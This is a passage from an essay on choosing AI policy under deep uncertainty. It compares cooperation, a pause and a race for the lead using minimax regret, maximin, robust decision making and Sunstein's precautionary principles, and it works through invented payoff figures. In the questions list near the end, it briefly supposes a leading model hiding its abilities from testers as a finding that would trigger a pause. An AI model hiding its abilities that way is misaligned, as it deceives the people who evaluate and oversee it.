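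**Minimax regret** means choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much better the decision maker could have done by knowing the truth. If alignment is easy, a government that paused gets 60 when it could have had 100, a regret of 40. If alignment is hard, a government that cooperated gets 50 when it could have had 80, a regret of 30. Under this rule, the choice here is cooperation.

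Regret counts missed benefits as well as harm, so it suits people who think both errors matter. It does not always favour going ahead. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) built 100 versions of a climate-economy model from the published literature, used them to produce candidate policies and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret. As its title indicates, allowing for errors in the models was a reason to cut emissions faster.

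Awkwardly, however, a government following the rule can change its preference between two plans because of another plan that it rejects. Suppose an adviser adds a fourth plan that pays 130 if alignment is hard and nothing if it is easy. The government would not choose this plan, since its largest regret is 100. But the plan raises the best result available in the hard case, so cooperation's largest regret rises to 80 and the pause's only to 50. The government now prefers the pause to cooperation.

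The three rules also differ in how reliable the later switch has to be. If nobody can lift a pause, cooperation is the better choice on expected value for any s above zero, on minimax regret for s above one third, and on maximin only for s above two thirds. People who agree that cooperation is the more flexible path can therefore still disagree about whether it is flexible enough.

The cooperation row also assumes that s is 0.5. Its 50 in the hard case is the average of 80, if the switch to a pause succeeds, and 20, if it fails. If people don't agree on that value of s, a failed switch should be listed as a separate outcome. Cooperation's worst case is then 20 and its largest regret is 60, so the pause does better on both rules. The case for cooperation under deep uncertainty therefore depends on a trustworthy estimate of s, which is one of the things people are uncertain about.

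With s back at a known 0.5, adding the state in which rivals race switches maximin's choice from the pause to cooperation, because the worst cases are now 10 for cooperation, 5 for the pause and zero for the lead. Cooperation still has the smallest regret, at 50 against 55 for the pause. Both results hold even if the third state is extremely unlikely, because neither rule uses probabilities. Gardiner would answer that only realistic threats belong on the list. That is sensible, but deciding which threats are realistic reintroduces a rough judgement of probability.

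### Improving the plan instead of ranking it

Robust decision making, a method that researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, avoids some of these problems. Analysts run a plan through many simulated futures and look for conditions that make it fail. They then change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. People who disagree about how likely a future is can still agree that a plan would fail in it.

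*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) recommends this method for AI. It argues that under deep uncertainty, ordinary planning tends to end in gridlock, because people can't agree on the assumptions, or in overconfidence, because the plan works only if its assumptions hold. It also finds that AI companies' safety policies are good at controlling what a single company releases but weak on what happens when something goes wrong across several organisations.

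Applying the method to the three-path example would reveal a few clear weaknesses. Cooperation fails when alignment is hard and s is low, and also when rivals race. A government that wanted to cooperate could therefore negotiate the text of a pause in advance, agree on which models nobody should publish, and keep enough computing capacity at home to avoid falling far behind. The pause fails when alignment is easy and r is low. A government that wanted to pause could insist on an end date or a rule that restrictions lapse unless members vote to renew them.

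Some of these repairs can damage the path they are meant to protect. Spare computing capacity may alarm rivals, and making a pause easy to exit weakens it. The analysts also still have to choose which futures to simulate, so they will miss any danger that nobody thought of.

### Precaution against irreversible harm

Many people think irreversible harm deserves extra weight whatever decision rule they use. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* develops this idea into two principles. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle is his advice, described earlier, to buy an option against such harm. Under the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, regulators should take special precautions against the worst cases. He defends the second principle partly because people often fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and because politicians tend to put off precautions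 with immediate costs and distant benefits.

For AI, the first principle supports giving something up now to keep a later pause possible. It doesn't determine how much to give up, or whether to choose a register of chips or an immediate halt.

One objection is that all three paths risk some irreversible harm, whether from published weights, an arms race or a pause that never ends. Sunstein (2003) raised the same objection to the strong precautionary principle in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calling it "literally paralyzing" because inaction and strict regulation both create risks, so the principle forbids both. His narrower principles avoid this paralysis only if somebody compares the irreversible harms on each side, and that comparison then largely determines the decision.

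The reason someone objects to irreversibility also matters. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) separates the economists' concern with flexibility from an ethical concern that some losses are different in kind. An economist might accept the loss of a forest if the option to keep it was worth less than the timber, while someone with the ethical concern might say that no amount of timber makes up for it. Human extinction is the clearest example of the second kind of loss, and a permanent end to self-government might be another. For people who see these losses as different in kind, scoring every outcome on a single scale from 0 to 100 distorts the choice.

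In his later work *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein suggests comparing the options without probabilities by asking how bad the worst case is compared with other bad outcomes, and what people lose by avoiding it. Suppose one option ranges from −5 to 10 and another from −6 to 15. Maximin favours the first, but that makes sense only if the difference between −5 and −6 is serious. If it is trivial and the difference between 10 and 15 is not, the second option is better.

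Sunstein (2019), in *Maximin*, calls maximin "a terrible idea" for most regulation. He warns that new technologies may also offer "miracles", benefits as uncertain and extreme as the worst cases. A society that spent heavily to remove every catastrophe it could imagine might have nothing left for dangers that were merely very bad and very likely. He also notes that advocates of maximin once applied it to nuclear power and genetically modified crops, examples that now look badly out of date.

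Sunstein's two questions are hard to apply to AI because both answers may be very large. Precautions that give up little are easy to justify. A reporting rule that takes a company a few hours a year, for example, loses almost nothing and might reveal a disaster in time to act. A twenty-year halt gives up a great deal, so it is justified only if the worst case is far worse than the other bad outcomes and the halt has a real prospect of preventing it. Sunstein says that decision makers must use judgement where simple rules don't settle the matter. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

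### The argument over the default

Readers raised the same problem in comments on the online version of Martin and colleagues' 2024 paper. One critic argued that even a modest chance that alignment is hard favours a pause, because misaligned AI would do so much more damage than a delay. The critic made an exception for people who think a pause has a reasonable chance of permanently preventing safe AI.

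The critic's point is about the size of H. Suppose that cooperation's payoff in the example's hard case is −1,000 instead of 20, and that nobody can lift a pause. Without switching, the pause is better once the chance of hard alignment exceeds about 4 per cent. This threshold rises to only 7 per cent if a cooperating government has an even chance of pausing later, and to 27 per cent if that chance is 90 per cent.

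The exception depends on the size of G. If a permanent pause would lose 1,000 in the easy case, instead of 40, then with no option to switch, the pause would be better only when the chance of hard alignment exceeded 48 per cent. People who value a very long and prosperous future might well accept a loss figure that large, since a permanent halt could rule that future out.

Martin and colleagues replied that the critic was comparing cooperation with a successful pause. A government might try for a pause and lose its lead, and someone else might then build a misaligned system that the government could otherwise have defended against. That would be as bad as anything cooperation risks. They think a half-successful pause is the worst result if alignment is feasible.

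Other readers disagreed about whether a pause could work. One thought it would take a totalitarian world government to police personal computers. Someone replied that this would be like controlling pseudoephedrine, a cold medicine that people can turn into methamphetamine. The sceptic answered that some of the medicine always gets past the controls, and that a similar failure with AI would be disastrous if a single escape could kill most of humanity.

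The example can show how the risk of a failed pause affects the critic's argument. We keep the payoff of −1,000 and assume that a cooperating government has an even chance of getting a working pause later if alignment proves hard. A failed attempt at a pause now has a payoff of 50 if alignment is easy and −1,000 if it is hard.

| Chance that alignment is hard | Chance of success an immediate pause needs |
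|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 30% | 60% |
| 50% | 54% |

If alignment is unlikely to be hard, an immediate pause is the better choice only if it is much more likely to work than a later one, because it gives up benefits even if no pause was needed. As hard alignment becomes more likely, that loss matters less, and the government should pause at whichever time the pause is more likely to work.

This fits Martin and colleagues' concession that their grid probably understates the case for a pause, especially for someone who gives significant weight to short timelines or hard alignment. Their concession is an informed guess, because they have not published a model with full probability distributions.

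Uncertainty about alignment still weakens the case for cooperation as the default, because it means some chance of catastrophe, which favours a pause. Cooperation remains the better default only if a later pause is likely enough to work. Someone who puts the odds of that at 80 per cent can keep the default, but someone who puts them at 20 per cent and takes seriously the possibility that alignment is hard has little reason to.

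The critic also thought that a lead makes sense only for a government that is confident that alignment will be easy, that it will win the race, and that it would be a better winner than its rival. The authors accepted much of this. They said their case for a lead requires easy or moderate alignment and good evidence that nobody can prevent a race, and that it depends less on which country wins than on whether one controlled project is safer than letting the technology spread. In the three-state example, the payoff of 60 assumes victory. If the government had only an even chance of winning, and losing had a payoff of 5, a lead would be worth choosing only when the chance of an unavoidable race exceeded 54 per cent, up from 34 per cent.

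### Questions to ask before relying on flexibility

A real government cannot look up s or r, but it can break each into questions that people can investigate. The order of the questions matters because a bad answer to an early one makes the later ones pointless.

1. **What finding would change the choice?** A government that plans to cooperate now and pause later should write down what would make it pause, such as proof that a leading model had hidden its abilities from testers. If its officials can't name any finding that would move them, flexibility has no value to them and they should choose the path that looks best today.

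2. **When will anyone know?** The finding has to arrive before the danger does. For a pause, the matching question is whether researchers could show that AI was safe while the pause still prevented them from building stronger systems.

3. **Who could act on it?** A pause needs at least the United States and China. The officials who receive the warning may also not be the ones with the power to respond to it.

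4. **Will the option still exist by then?** Published weights, cheaper training or a rival's hidden project may have removed it. Expertise and chip factories may likewise have disappeared by the time governments want to lift a long pause.

A choice can be hard to reverse even when each step needed to reverse it is fairly likely. Suppose a cooperating government thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that clear evidence of danger would arrive in time, a 60 per cent chance that it would then act, a 50 per cent chance that its partners would agree, and an 80 per cent chance that governments could still enforce a pause. Multiplying these gives s, the chance of reversing cooperation, a value of only 0.17. Suppose also that lifting a pause would require convincing evidence of safety, which has a 50 per cent chance of arriving, and that each of two states with a veto has an 80 per cent chance of accepting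 it. Then r, the chance of reversing the pause, is 0.32, so on these invented figures the pause would be easier to reverse. Raising the partners' chance of agreement from 50 to 100 per cent would increase s to 0.34 and make cooperation slightly easier to reverse than the pause.

More precise information can also make an arrangement more likely to collapse. *Irreversible Failure Reverses the Value of Information* (Kirk, 2026) models situations in which people may take a step that permanently destroys an arrangement once their beliefs cross some threshold. For example, a state might plan to leave a pause if it thinks its partner is more likely than not to be cheating. It currently puts the chance at 30 per cent, so it stays. If inspectors could tell it the truth, there would be a 30 per cent chance that it left. Kirk's model treats the arrangement's survival as the goal, though a state whose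 partner is cheating may be right to leave. Even so, governments should agree on how to respond to bad news before they build the tools to find it.

If the answer to the fourth question is that the option will be gone before the evidence arrives, the government has to either decide based on what it knows now or act to keep the option open longer. To keep a later pause possible, for example, it could ask other developers to hold back the weights of their most capable models this year, while the evidence that would justify the request is still incomplete.
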